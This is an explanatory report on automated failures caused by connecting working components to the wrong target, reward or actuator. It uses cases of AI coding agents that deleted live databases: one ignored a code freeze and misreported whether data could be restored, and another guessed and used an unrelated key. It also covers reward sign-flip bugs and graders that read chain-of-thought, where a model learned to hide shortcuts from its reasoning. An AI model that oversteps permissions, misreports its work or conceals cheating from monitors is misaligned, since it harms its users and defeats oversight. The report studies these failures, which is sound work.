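# How often automated systems fail because a working component was connected to the wrong target, reward or actuator

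## What counts as connecting a working component to the wrong thing

Automated systems sometimes do harm even though the part that makes the decisions works as its designers intended. The fault is in what that part reads or acts on. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C to heat a bedroom, but the installer has put the temperature sensor in a corridor that stays at 15 °C all winter. The controller runs the heater whenever the reading is below 20 °C, so the heater never switches off. If the heater puts out 2,000 watts, and the bedroom loses 80 watts for every degree it is warmer than the corridor, the room warms until its losses match the heater's output, at 15 + 2000/80 = 40 °C. A bench test would show the controller switching at the right readings, and replacing it with a more accurate one would leave the bedroom just as hot.

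Builders sometimes connect a working component to the wrong thing. The U.S. Department of Energy tells householders to keep thermostats away from drafts, doorways and direct sunlight, because a bad position causes "ghost readings". ACHR News' *Problems Found in the Field*, a trade article on fixing underperforming buildings, lists thermostats in the wrong place on the design drawings and valves that installers fitted backward. These flaws can go unnoticed until the building has been in use for some time.

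### The terms

This kind of failure could be called "objective misbinding", though that is not a standard term. The closest published wording is "coefficient misbinding", from *OptArgus* (2026), which lists errors that language models make when they turn a business problem into an optimization program. In this error, a cost multiplies the wrong variable. For example, suppose a delivery firm pays a fixed cost F<sub>k</sub> for each vehicle k it sends out. The program should add up F<sub>k</sub>y<sub>k</sub>, where y<sub>k</sub> is 1 if vehicle k is in use and 0 otherwise. If the program instead multiplies F<sub>k</sub> by the variable that marks each stretch of road the vehicle drives, it charges the fixed cost again at every stretch, and the solver minimizes the wrong total cost.

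That usage covers only one corner of the subject, so a plainer vocabulary is more useful:

- A **component** is the part that decides, controls or optimizes: a trained model, a flight controller, a trading program.
- A **target** is the object that the builders want an action to affect, such as a test database or a particular account.
- A **reward** is the score that training pushes a model to increase.
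- An **actuator** is whatever turns a command into an effect: a motor, a valve, a software tool that can write or delete.
- A **wiring error** occurs when builders connect a component that meets its specification to something other than what they intended.

A case counts if the component meets its specification and the builders intended a different connection. The connection can be a physical wire, a database address or a network permission, and it can carry input to the component, as with the corridor sensor, or output from it.

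### The swap test

To tell a wiring error from a bad component, we need to change the connection and the component separately and compare the rates of harm. Let H(c, w) be the rate of harm with component c and connection w, and let w* be the connection the builders intended. Restoring the intended connection in the system that did the harm, while keeping its component, gives H(c, w*). Keeping the wrong connection and replacing the component with another, c′, that meets the same specification gives H(c′, w).

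| H(c, w*): connection restored | H(c′, w): component replaced | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| near zero | still high | wiring error |
| still high | lower | flaw in the component |
| lower | lower | joint cause |
| still high | still high | poor goal, or two separate faults |

Once the bedroom has had time to warm up, it is above 25 °C for every hour of the winter with the thermostat's existing wiring, and never with the correct wiring. If the wiring stays as it is, replacing the thermostat with any other built to the same rule makes no difference, so the fault is a wiring error.

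The swap test, whose name and notation were devised for this report, applies ordinary but-for causation: would the harm have happened but for this one thing? When two faults are each enough to cause the harm, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, which is why the last row of the table is ambiguous. Suppose the sensor is in the corridor and the controller's relay has also welded itself shut. Moving the sensor or replacing the controller leaves the bedroom hot, and only doing both helps. An investigator who stops after finding the welded relay will not count the misplaced sensor. Resolving the ambiguity takes a third measurement, H(c′, w*), with both changed. If it is near zero, there were two faults, each sufficient alone. If it stays high, the goal itself is the likely cause.

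Without the phrase "that meets the same specification", nearly every wiring error would count as a component's shortcoming, because a component with enough safeguards can survive almost any connection. For example, a thermostat with a three-hour cut-out would keep the bedroom from overheating even with its sensor in the corridor. But the cut-out is an extra requirement, and the original controller was not defective for lacking it.

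Engineers can sometimes make such changes on a live system. *Quiver* (2016) describes a method for finding how the control points of a building's ventilation depend on one another. The method changes one point, records which others move, and, where a link is in doubt, repeats the change while holding a third point fixed. In five zones of one building, it was right about 73.5% of the links, with 18.4% false positives and 8.1% false negatives. These errors occurred even though the experimenters could change the system freely. Nobody can do that after an accident, and the values of H are usually judgments from records.

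If a model was trained on the wrong reward signal, connecting the right one afterwards does not change what the model has learned. The model has to be retrained with the right signal before the harm is measured again.

### When both changes help

Joint causes are not rare. The best measurements of them concern AI agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied "tool-result misbinding", in which a tool returns a correct result but the surrounding software delivers it to the wrong task. In the paper's example, one task looks up order 1837, the software delivers the result to a separate task that is meant to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

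The experiment comes close to a swap test, although its purpose was different. The team kept the wrong delivery and changed the model. Across eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of work, an average share of 0.649 of trials ended in a wrong lasting change. The share ranged from 0.019 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.967 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation and the choice of framework for less than 1%. The team also repaired the connection by adding a check that matches each result to the request that produced it and blocks any that don't match before the agent sees them. In email and file-sharing tasks with GPT-5.5, the only model they tried this on, error rates fell from between 0.70 and 1.00 to zero. Changing the model and repairing the connection can each lower the harm, so both the model and the connection contribute to the failures.

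That verdict holds only for results that are visibly about the wrong object. When Zhi and colleagues replayed results about the right object at the wrong moment (out of date, already used, or out of order), most combinations of model and framework failed in every trial. Qwen3.8-Max, which had rejected every wrong-object result in the file-sharing tasks, failed every time on these replayed results. Replacing the component hardly helps with such failures, and they look much more like pure wiring errors. The line between the two categories depends partly on how well the available components detect a bad connection, so it will move as models improve.

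One could also object that an agent's job includes checking where a result came from, in which case the models that failed did not meet their specification. No model's specification is precise enough to settle this, which makes AI failures much more difficult to count than thermostat failures.

### Failures that are not wiring errors

**Misspecification** means that the builders connected the goal as they intended, but the goal was a poor one. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, use the example of asking for coffee. A friend will not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, though nobody ruled those out. A machine that brought the beans would have met the request as worded. *Misaligned by Design* gives another example, in models that assist with decisions such as diagnosing pneumonia. A missed case does far more harm than a false alarm,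 so developers commonly build that imbalance into the loss function, the formula that scores errors in training. In both applications studied, it would have been better to train without the imbalance and adjust the predictions afterwards. The loss function reached the model as planned, so there was no wrong connection to correct.

**Goal misgeneralization** occurs when a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a failure in which a learned program competently pursues an undesired goal that gives good performance in training but bad performance in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with a video game in which the agent earns a reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin is at the end of the level. When the coin is moved, the agent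 still runs to the end. The reward was correct and correctly connected, and an agent that had learned to pursue the coin would do well in the same game, so the test places the fault in the component. A more capable component can make this failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world changes and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

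A trained model meets its specification if it passes the tests its builders set, under the conditions they built it for. Requiring it to satisfy its training objective fully would be too strict. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training practically never achieves this, however well the designers specified the objective, because approximation, estimation and optimization each add error. Under that standard, no trained model would count as a working component, so AI systems couldn't have wiring errors at all. Under the looser standard, a working model still has some imperfection, which counts as a cause only if removing it would lower the harm.

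**Bugs inside the component** are simpler. If a programmer reverses the comparison in the thermostat's code, the thermostat heats whenever the reading is above 20 °C. The bedroom then overheats once it passes 20 °C, even with the sensor in the right room, and replacing the controller with a correct one fixes the problem.

Attacks can produce the same pattern as a wiring error, so the swap test will not separate them. Security researchers have long called one family of these attacks "misbinding". *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a user trying to pair two devices they are holding. An attacker controls one of the devices and makes it relay the exchange, so the user approves a link to some other device. The protocol works correctly and the connection is still wrong, but the attacker caused this deliberately, so a count of wiring errors has to exclude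 such cases by their origin.

**Risks knowingly accepted** do not count, because nobody was mistaken about the connection. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Space Shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flight with a potential problem still open, and just over 4,000 components in the most critical classes. If an AI agent's test environment has a path to the open internet, that is a wiring error if the engineers believed the environment was sealed, and an accepted risk if they knew about the path and went ahead. Incident reports often leave out what the engineers knew.

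### Component interaction accidents

Safety engineering already has a category for accidents in which every part works. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes component failure accidents, in which one or more parts do not perform their intended function, from component interaction accidents, which arise between parts that all satisfy their requirements. Her leading example of the second kind is the Mars Polar Lander. When its landing legs swung out during descent, they produced a brief spurious signal, which was normal and expected. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate touchdown, so the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines too early.

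Leveson's class of component interaction accidents is a good deal wider than wrong connections. The lander's leg sensors were connected to the software the designers intended, but the designers were wrong about what signals that connection would carry. The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, another of Leveson's cases, hardly involved a connection at all. A docking ramp did not suit the ship, the crew was behind schedule, the captain could not see the bow doors, and the open car deck let water run freely. People in separate departments had each made reasonable decisions given the information they had, and 193 people died. Leveson also holds that picking out one root cause in such a chain is arbitrary. *Engineering a Safer World* warns that component interaction accidents are becoming more common as designs grow more complex, but this warning covers the wider class and gives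 no rate for wrong connections.

Leveson's accident model treats a system as layers of control, in which parts issue commands to one another and receive feedback. Several groups have applied it to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the accident model's hazard analysis method and points out that an advanced AI model sits among input filters, output monitors, identity checks and many other components, whose interactions could produce behavior that studying each one separately would not reveal. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the accident model is also useful for AI systems. It also notes that Leveson built the accident model partly to avoid probabilistic risk assessment, on the view that the probabilities are unknowable. That objection also applies to estimating how often wiring errors happen.

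Counting is also difficult because, as Peter B. Ladkin observes, whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how the analyst divides the system into parts. The swap test depends on this division too. Connecting a heating controller to the corridor sensor is a wiring error if the controller is the component, but an internal fault if the component is the whole heating system, including the sensor. There may be no single correct division. The practical remedy is to set the boundary before looking at the accident and use the same one in every case, with the component ending at the part that decides. Sensors, addresses, permissions and reward signals then all count as connections.

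## The right action on the wrong target

Software developers routinely wipe test databases. The same command would also wipe the live database that serves customers. It is safe only because it is connected to the test database, and that connection is often just a line in a settings file.

### How a command finds its object

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to empty the orders table in a test database. The agent runs a script, which reaches the table in four steps:

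1. The script contains a name such as DATABASE_URL. It looks up the environment variable with that name, a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it.
2. The value of the variable is an address, which identifies a server and one database on it.
3. The script presents a credential, either a password or a token (a long string that works as a key).
4. The server checks that the credential permits deletion, and deletes the rows.

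Nothing in this chain checks that the database is the one the developer meant.

A program that looks up a database address by the name of a setting can get the wrong address. Developers often keep these settings in a file called .env, and *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions a case in which that file pointed at the live database. An agent asked to change one field used an override named in the tool's own warning, and 87 tables were deleted. By default, many programs that load a .env file leave a variable alone if it already has a value, so a live address set earlier in the terminal takes priority over the test address in the file. Similar names can also lead to the wrong database. On Replit, a platform where people build apps by instructing an AI agent, a project may have settings called DATABASE_URL, SUPABASE_DATABASE_URL and NEON_DATABASE_URL.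 Replit's documentation explains that NEON_DATABASE_URL is left over from a database upgrade, and that an app uses whichever setting its code reads.

Separate credentials for the test and live servers give some accidental protection. Suppose a script picks up the live address in 1 of every 1,000 runs. If it still sends the test password, the live server refuses the login and no harm follows. But the address and password are often stored in the same line of text, so a script that picks up the wrong address also picks up the matching password, and every one of those runs logs in to the live server.

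Some commands also take several addresses and treat them differently. Older versions of Prisma, a database tool made by Madden's company, plan changes using a "shadow database", a scratch copy on which the tool replays all earlier changes. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. It usually creates the copy itself, but hosting companies often don't allow that, in which case the developer has to supply its address. If the developer enters the live database's address instead, a command for planning a change erases the live data.

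### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older name for a related failure, taken from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). The paper describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. It also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the company lost its billing information.

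The compiler had authority from both its users and the company, but no way to indicate whose authority it was using. Hardy observes that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the extra permission.

The request reached the file that the user had named, but the compiler opened it with the wrong authority. In a wiring error, the authority can be proper. A developer who owns both the test and the live database, for example, has the right to wipe either one. Hardy's remedy replaces file names with "capabilities", references that identify an object and carry the permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, but a developer who gives the live database's capability to a program that wipes scratch databases still loses the live database.

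The two failures overlap when a permission is broader than its builders intended. Tymshare's staff needed the compiler to write one file but gave it access to a whole directory. A narrower permission would have protected the billing file, and any other compiler built to the same specification would have overwritten it. By the swap test, this is a wiring error if the user meant no harm, which Hardy leaves open. Later work often treats the problem as an attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gives the first formal definition of a program that is free of such attacks. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make confused deputies more common. An agent that used its owner's passwords to follow instructions hidden in a web page would be a confused deputy, but it would not count as a wiring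 error because an attacker planned it.

### Reported deletions in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent on an app. He had told the agent to change nothing, but according to Fortune (2025), it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from the live database. It told Lemkin that the platform's restore function would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

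Replit's platform had connected the agent to the live database. Lemkin writes on SaaStr that the agent had direct access to live data during development, and that his team never expected the app's development and live databases to be the same. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that this "should never be possible", and the company began to separate the two databases automatically.

The shared database and the agent's failure to obey the freeze jointly caused the loss. If development had used a separate database, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Lemkin would also have lost nothing if the agent had obeyed the freeze, even with the shared database. The agent's action counts as a cause because of the freeze. Without it, resetting what looked like test data would have been ordinary development work, and the shared database alone would explain the loss.

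The Claude Opus 5 case of July 2026 seems to be a purer example of a wrong address. A developer was using Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the developer connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure unsupervised. The agent ran a Prisma planning command and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma wiped the live database and started to rebuild it from out-of-date files. All 22 tables lost their contents, including almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared completely because the old files didn't include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content (AI Incident Database, *Incident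 1676*, 2026).

The command would have been harmless if the shadow field had held a scratch database's address, but no replacement agent could have run it safely with the live address there. Although this resembles a wiring error, the agent had filled in the field itself. The developer had deliberately connected the agent to the live database, and a more careful agent with the same access could have used a scratch database. If the component ends at the part that decides, then filling in the field was part of the agent's conduct, and the fault is in the component. The developer also wrote that two older models had never wiped the database, but this is weak evidence that the agent was at fault, since nothing shows that the older models had the same access or ran the same command.

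Madden argues that cases like this one "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools that make it too easy to lose data. He was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, but his criticism also applies to his own company's earlier product. The criticism is fair, because a planning command that silently wipes the database at whatever address it receives is dangerous for people too. However, the agent could have used the tool safely and didn't.

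An agent can also wipe a database by taking the wrong action on the right target. In *Critical Bug Report*, for example, a user of the Antigravity coding tool describes asking for help with administrator access to an app. The agent said it had tried to reset the administrator's password and deleted all the tables in the process.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It found that some credentials did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a key it had found in a file unrelated to the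 task. A single request deleted the live volume and the backups stored with it, in nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, car rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

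The accounts differ on how the agent got its access. Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but this one had access to everything in the account, and concedes that the set-up process did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes an agent that had permission to work with live access. Crane and Railway's version is more likely, because they had the most direct knowledge and both say that the agent found the token.

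A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab describes Railway's tokens as differing in which workspaces, projects or environments they cover, not in which operations they allow. A token for managing the domains of live services would have to cover the live environment, so it could presumably delete volumes there too. Crane's complaint seems right on this point.

Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), after another customer lost a volume on 13 April.

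When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This answer is not reliable evidence of the cause.

A language model composes such an explanation afterwards from the text of the session, and Replit's agent had been wrong even about whether Lemkin could restore his data. Neither Crane nor Railway explains how the live volume's identifier ended up in a staging task. Nothing in the identifier, which began 3d2c42fb, showed that the volume was live.

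A token limited to domains would have made the request fail, and an agent that stopped to ask would never have sent it. The PocketOS incident is therefore another failure with joint causes. The agent also broke at least one of its rules. In its reply to Crane, it quoted an instruction never to guess and admitted that it had guessed. It also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code. The wording of that rule doesn't cover deleting a storage volume, though its purpose surely does.

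Human error, not an AI agent, probably caused the deletion of a finished television season in October 2026. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted the edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an agent, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* noted that no report gave the agent's task. TV4's investigation then found that human error had caused the deletion, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survives, but the season must be re-edited and will not air until 2027.

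TV4 was not neutral, because it had commissioned the show it was investigating. But its finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim, and the swap test can't be applied without knowing the task, command or permission involved. The case should stay out of any count of AI failures unless better evidence appears. The same goes for a claim from September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* attributes it to a Reddit post that is no longer online.

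### Connections that an agent makes while running

Unlike a thermostat, which cannot move its own sensor, an agent can find a key, pick an address and connect itself to something its builders never considered. PocketOS's agent did this with a key that gave it too much access. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *'I leaked secrets'* that another agent, a coding assistant, could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. Udinmwen also reports that the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions, which suggests a habit more than a reaction to one missing file.

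Both of these are arguably integration errors. Someone left the token in a file that the agent could read, and someone started the coding assistant where it could read live passwords. Crane argues that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. On this view, anyone who deploys an agent has connected it to everything it can reach, whether they meant to or not.

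This argument proves too much, because any harm an agent does requires some kind of access, so even deliberate sabotage would count as an integration error. We also don't judge people or ordinary programs this way. If an administrator finds a master key in an unrelated folder and uses it to delete a volume without checking which one it is, most investigators would blame both the administrator and whoever left the key there. If a programmer writes code that reads and prints every password whenever a configuration file is missing, the code has a bug, even though restoring the file would hide it. An agent has the same fault if it decides on its own to read and print the passwords when the file is missing.

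A more useful approach separates what an agent has access to from what it does with that access. Builders decide the access, and if it is wider than they intended, they have made a wrong connection. How the agent uses it is the agent's own conduct. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent has access to a dangerous key, and q the share of those runs in which it misuses the key. The rate of harm is then p × q. Reducing either number to zero removes the harm, so the swap test will usually indicate a joint cause. But if q is about equal for every agent that meets the specification, replacing the agent makes no difference, and the failure is a wiring error.

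Nobody appears to have measured q for a situation like the one at PocketOS. The closest figures come from Zhi and colleagues, who found that failure rates for misdelivered tool results differed greatly between models. If q varies anywhere near as much, the choice of agent matters a great deal.

| Case | Was the agent's reach wider than intended? | What the agent did | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 deleted tables | Probably: the settings file held the live address | Overrode a warning | Closest to a wiring error |
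| Replit | Yes: development and live data shared a database | Broke the freeze | Joint cause |
| PocketOS | Yes: a token for domains could delete volumes | Chose the key and sent the deletion | Joint cause |
| Claude Opus 5 | No: the developer granted live access | Put the live address in the shadow field | Flaw in the component |
| Missing configuration file | Probably: live passwords were readable | Read every variable and leaked passwords | Joint cause |

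The interpretation of the 87 deleted tables is based on Madden's brief description. An agent that believes it is working on a test database has good reason to override a warning about data loss, so another agent might well have done the same. Nobody reran these events with a different agent, so the other interpretations depend on judgments about what a better agent would have done.

A strict count of wiring errors would therefore include at most one of these five cases, while one that allowed joint causes would include four. In the Opus 5 case, the classification depends partly on who made the connection. If the developer had put the live address in the shadow field a week earlier, the same command would have erased the same tables, but the failure would have been a wiring error. An agent can also cause a wiring error, for instance by writing a mistake into a settings file that another program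 reads the following week.

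## Training signals attached to the wrong thing

When a training signal is connected to the wrong thing, repairing the connection is not enough, because the model keeps what it has already learned. By contrast, a wrong database address causes damage when a command runs, and correcting the address prevents a repeat.

### How a reward reaches a model

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and score. For a language model, according to *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), this means sampling several texts, rewarding the model for the good ones and penalizing it for the bad ones. Each attempt, or episode, goes through roughly five steps:

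1. The training software gives the model a task and records what it produces, which can include written reasoning, calls to software tools and a final answer.
2. The software selects part of this record and sends it to a grader. The grader may be a fixed rule, such as a set of tests for a computer program, or a second model that reads the text and rates it.
3. The grader returns a number.
4. The software combines that number with any penalties to give the reward, R.
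5. The learning algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat episodes that earned more than average, and less likely to repeat the others.

In the simplest version of the last step, the algorithm changes the model's parameters θ in proportion to

(R − b) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x)

where x is the task, y is the output, π<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) is the model's probability of producing that output, and b is the average reward. The gradient, ∇<sub>θ</sub>, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. Suppose two answers to the same question earn 8 and 2, so that b is 5. The first answer gets a push of +3 and the second a push of −3. If a programmer reverses the sign of the rewards, they become −8 and −2, the average becomes −5, and the pushes swap. The model now learns to prefer the worse answer.

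A working grader can be connected incorrectly at step 2 or step 4. At step 2, the software can send it material it wasn't meant to score, such as the model's reasoning or the answer to another task. At step 4, the software can give a term in the reward the wrong sign. In either case, the learning algorithm receives only a number, with no information about where it came from.

### The sign-flip case

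The best-known example of a reversed reward comes from an OpenAI experiment described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team trained a version of GPT-2, one of OpenAI's first language models, to continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" style. People picked the best of four continuations. The team trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its score, r, to train the language model.

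Pushing r as high as possible ruins the text. When the team trained a model on a reward built from Amazon reviews, with nothing to keep the text natural, the model wrote strings of adverbs such as "easily easily easily" in the middle of a story. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

π is the model in training, ρ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when π is more likely than ρ to write y. Its average over π's outputs is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The original model rarely writes gibberish, so the penalty is large if the model in training starts writing it.

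Ziegler and colleagues describe a bug, introduced when the code was reorganized, that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty for drifting from the original language model. As a result, the model pursued negative sentiment while staying close to natural language.

The paper doesn't give the faulty formula, but from its description, the first flip seems to have reversed the sign of the whole of R, giving −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for drifting. The second flip probably reversed only the penalty term, giving −r − β log(π/ρ), which penalized drift again but left the rating reversed.

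To see the effect of each flip, suppose there are only four possible continuations, with invented probabilities and ratings, and β is 0.5. Ziegler and colleagues give the best policy for the correct formula, which is to write each continuation with probability proportional to ρe<sup>r/β</sup>. With both flips, this becomes ρe<sup>−r/β</sup>. With the first flip alone, the reward rises as the model drifts further from ρ, so the best policy is to always write the one continuation with the highest value of −r − β log ρ.

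| Continuation | Original model (ρ) | Rating (r) | Correct signs | Whole reward flipped | Both flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | +1 | 76% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −4 | near 0% | 0% | 97.6% |
| Gibberish | one in a trillion | 0 | near 0% | 100% | near 0% |

The gibberish wins in the fifth column, despite its unremarkable rating, because the original model was so unlikely to write it. Once the penalty works again, the fluent text with the worst rating wins instead.

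In the real experiment, the worst-rated text was sexually explicit. Labelers had instructions to treat such content as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. Because the rating was reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. More accurate ratings would have made this worse, since they would have identified the forbidden content more precisely.

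By the swap test, this is about as clear a wiring error as there could be, because a better reward model would not have helped while the signs were wrong. The same method worked with the correct signs, and labelers preferred the trained model's happy continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases. The mistake lay between the grader and the learning algorithm, both of which worked correctly. It therefore differs from the reversed comparison in the thermostat's code, which was a bug inside the part that decides. Control engineers call this fault a reversed feedback loop.

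The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the bug only when the run had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any labeler could halt a faulty training run. This would probably have worked here because the output was clearly not cheerful fiction, but a wrong connection is much harder to catch when the output looks normal.

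### Written reasoning sent to the grader

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought (CoT), is useful for safety because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. Developers therefore try to keep graders from scoring it.

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a shortcut always earns 1 point. A grader reads the model's reasoning and deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.2, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. The penalty makes honesty score higher than cheating openly, but the model scores highest by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

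In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the assessment gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments, each of which is a task with tools and a scoring rule.

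This is a wiring error by the definition used here, because Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning away from the graders and the software delivered it to them anyway. The same risk assessment mentions another exposure, which the company does not call an error. Anthropic had filtered some training examples, taken from earlier models' transcripts, with tools that could read the reasoning. If it chose to do that, this was an accepted exception and not a wiring error, though the effect on a model might be similar.

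The extent of the harm from the error is unclear. In some of the affected episodes, the reward code included preference models, which rate text much as a person would, and the reasoning could well have influenced their scores. Code that only ran a set of tests would have returned the same score whether or not it received the reasoning. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

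Google has better evidence of what such an error can do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the run, while features of the model's solutions that usually go with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

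The number of shortcuts that the model admitted to probably fell only slightly, despite the 61% figure. If shortcuts increased in line with the features of the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. So the model probably still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen sharply when it had probably risen.

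Google also had a comparison close to the first half of the swap test. After engineers removed the grader's access to the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in a similar run. This is good evidence that the grader's access caused the drop in such talk in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise, because models often find more shortcuts as training goes on, and the quoted passage doesn't give the corresponding figure for the second run. Google describes the first run as small and separate from any production model, and its penalty targeted exactly the behavior that the reasoning revealed. Graders with a different purpose might have much less effect.

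### How long the leaks lasted

The leak at Anthropic was not obvious from the outside, and it lasted through the training of two models and part of the training of a third.

It was not the first, either. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, counts at least two independent technical errors, including an earlier one that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, though apparently because Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this. If nobody had decided what the grader should see, there was no intended connection to depart from, so the Opus 4 case is not a clear wiring error.

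Redwood's main complaint is that Anthropic, after finding the first error, did not change its procedures enough to prevent another of exactly the same kind. Redwood suggests, in what it labels as speculation, that many groups were building environments in parallel, that each could make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also credits Anthropic with reporting the errors, and notes that the company's case for the model's safety did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning.

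The suggested checks take little work. One is to read exactly what the grader received in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes leak, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones is 0.92<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 4,000. To recognize a leak, the person reading them has to know that reasoning shouldn't be there. The earlier error occurred at a rate of 0.01%, so a sample of the same size would include a leak only about 1% of the time. Redwood suggests concentrating some of the audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

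The other check is automated. Engineers take a finished episode, alter only the reasoning, and run the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is receiving the reasoning. This check can cover far more episodes than a person can read, but it misses cases in which the grader receives the reasoning without it affecting the score. Reading the grader's inputs catches those cases too, which matter because someone may later replace the grader with one whose scores are affected.

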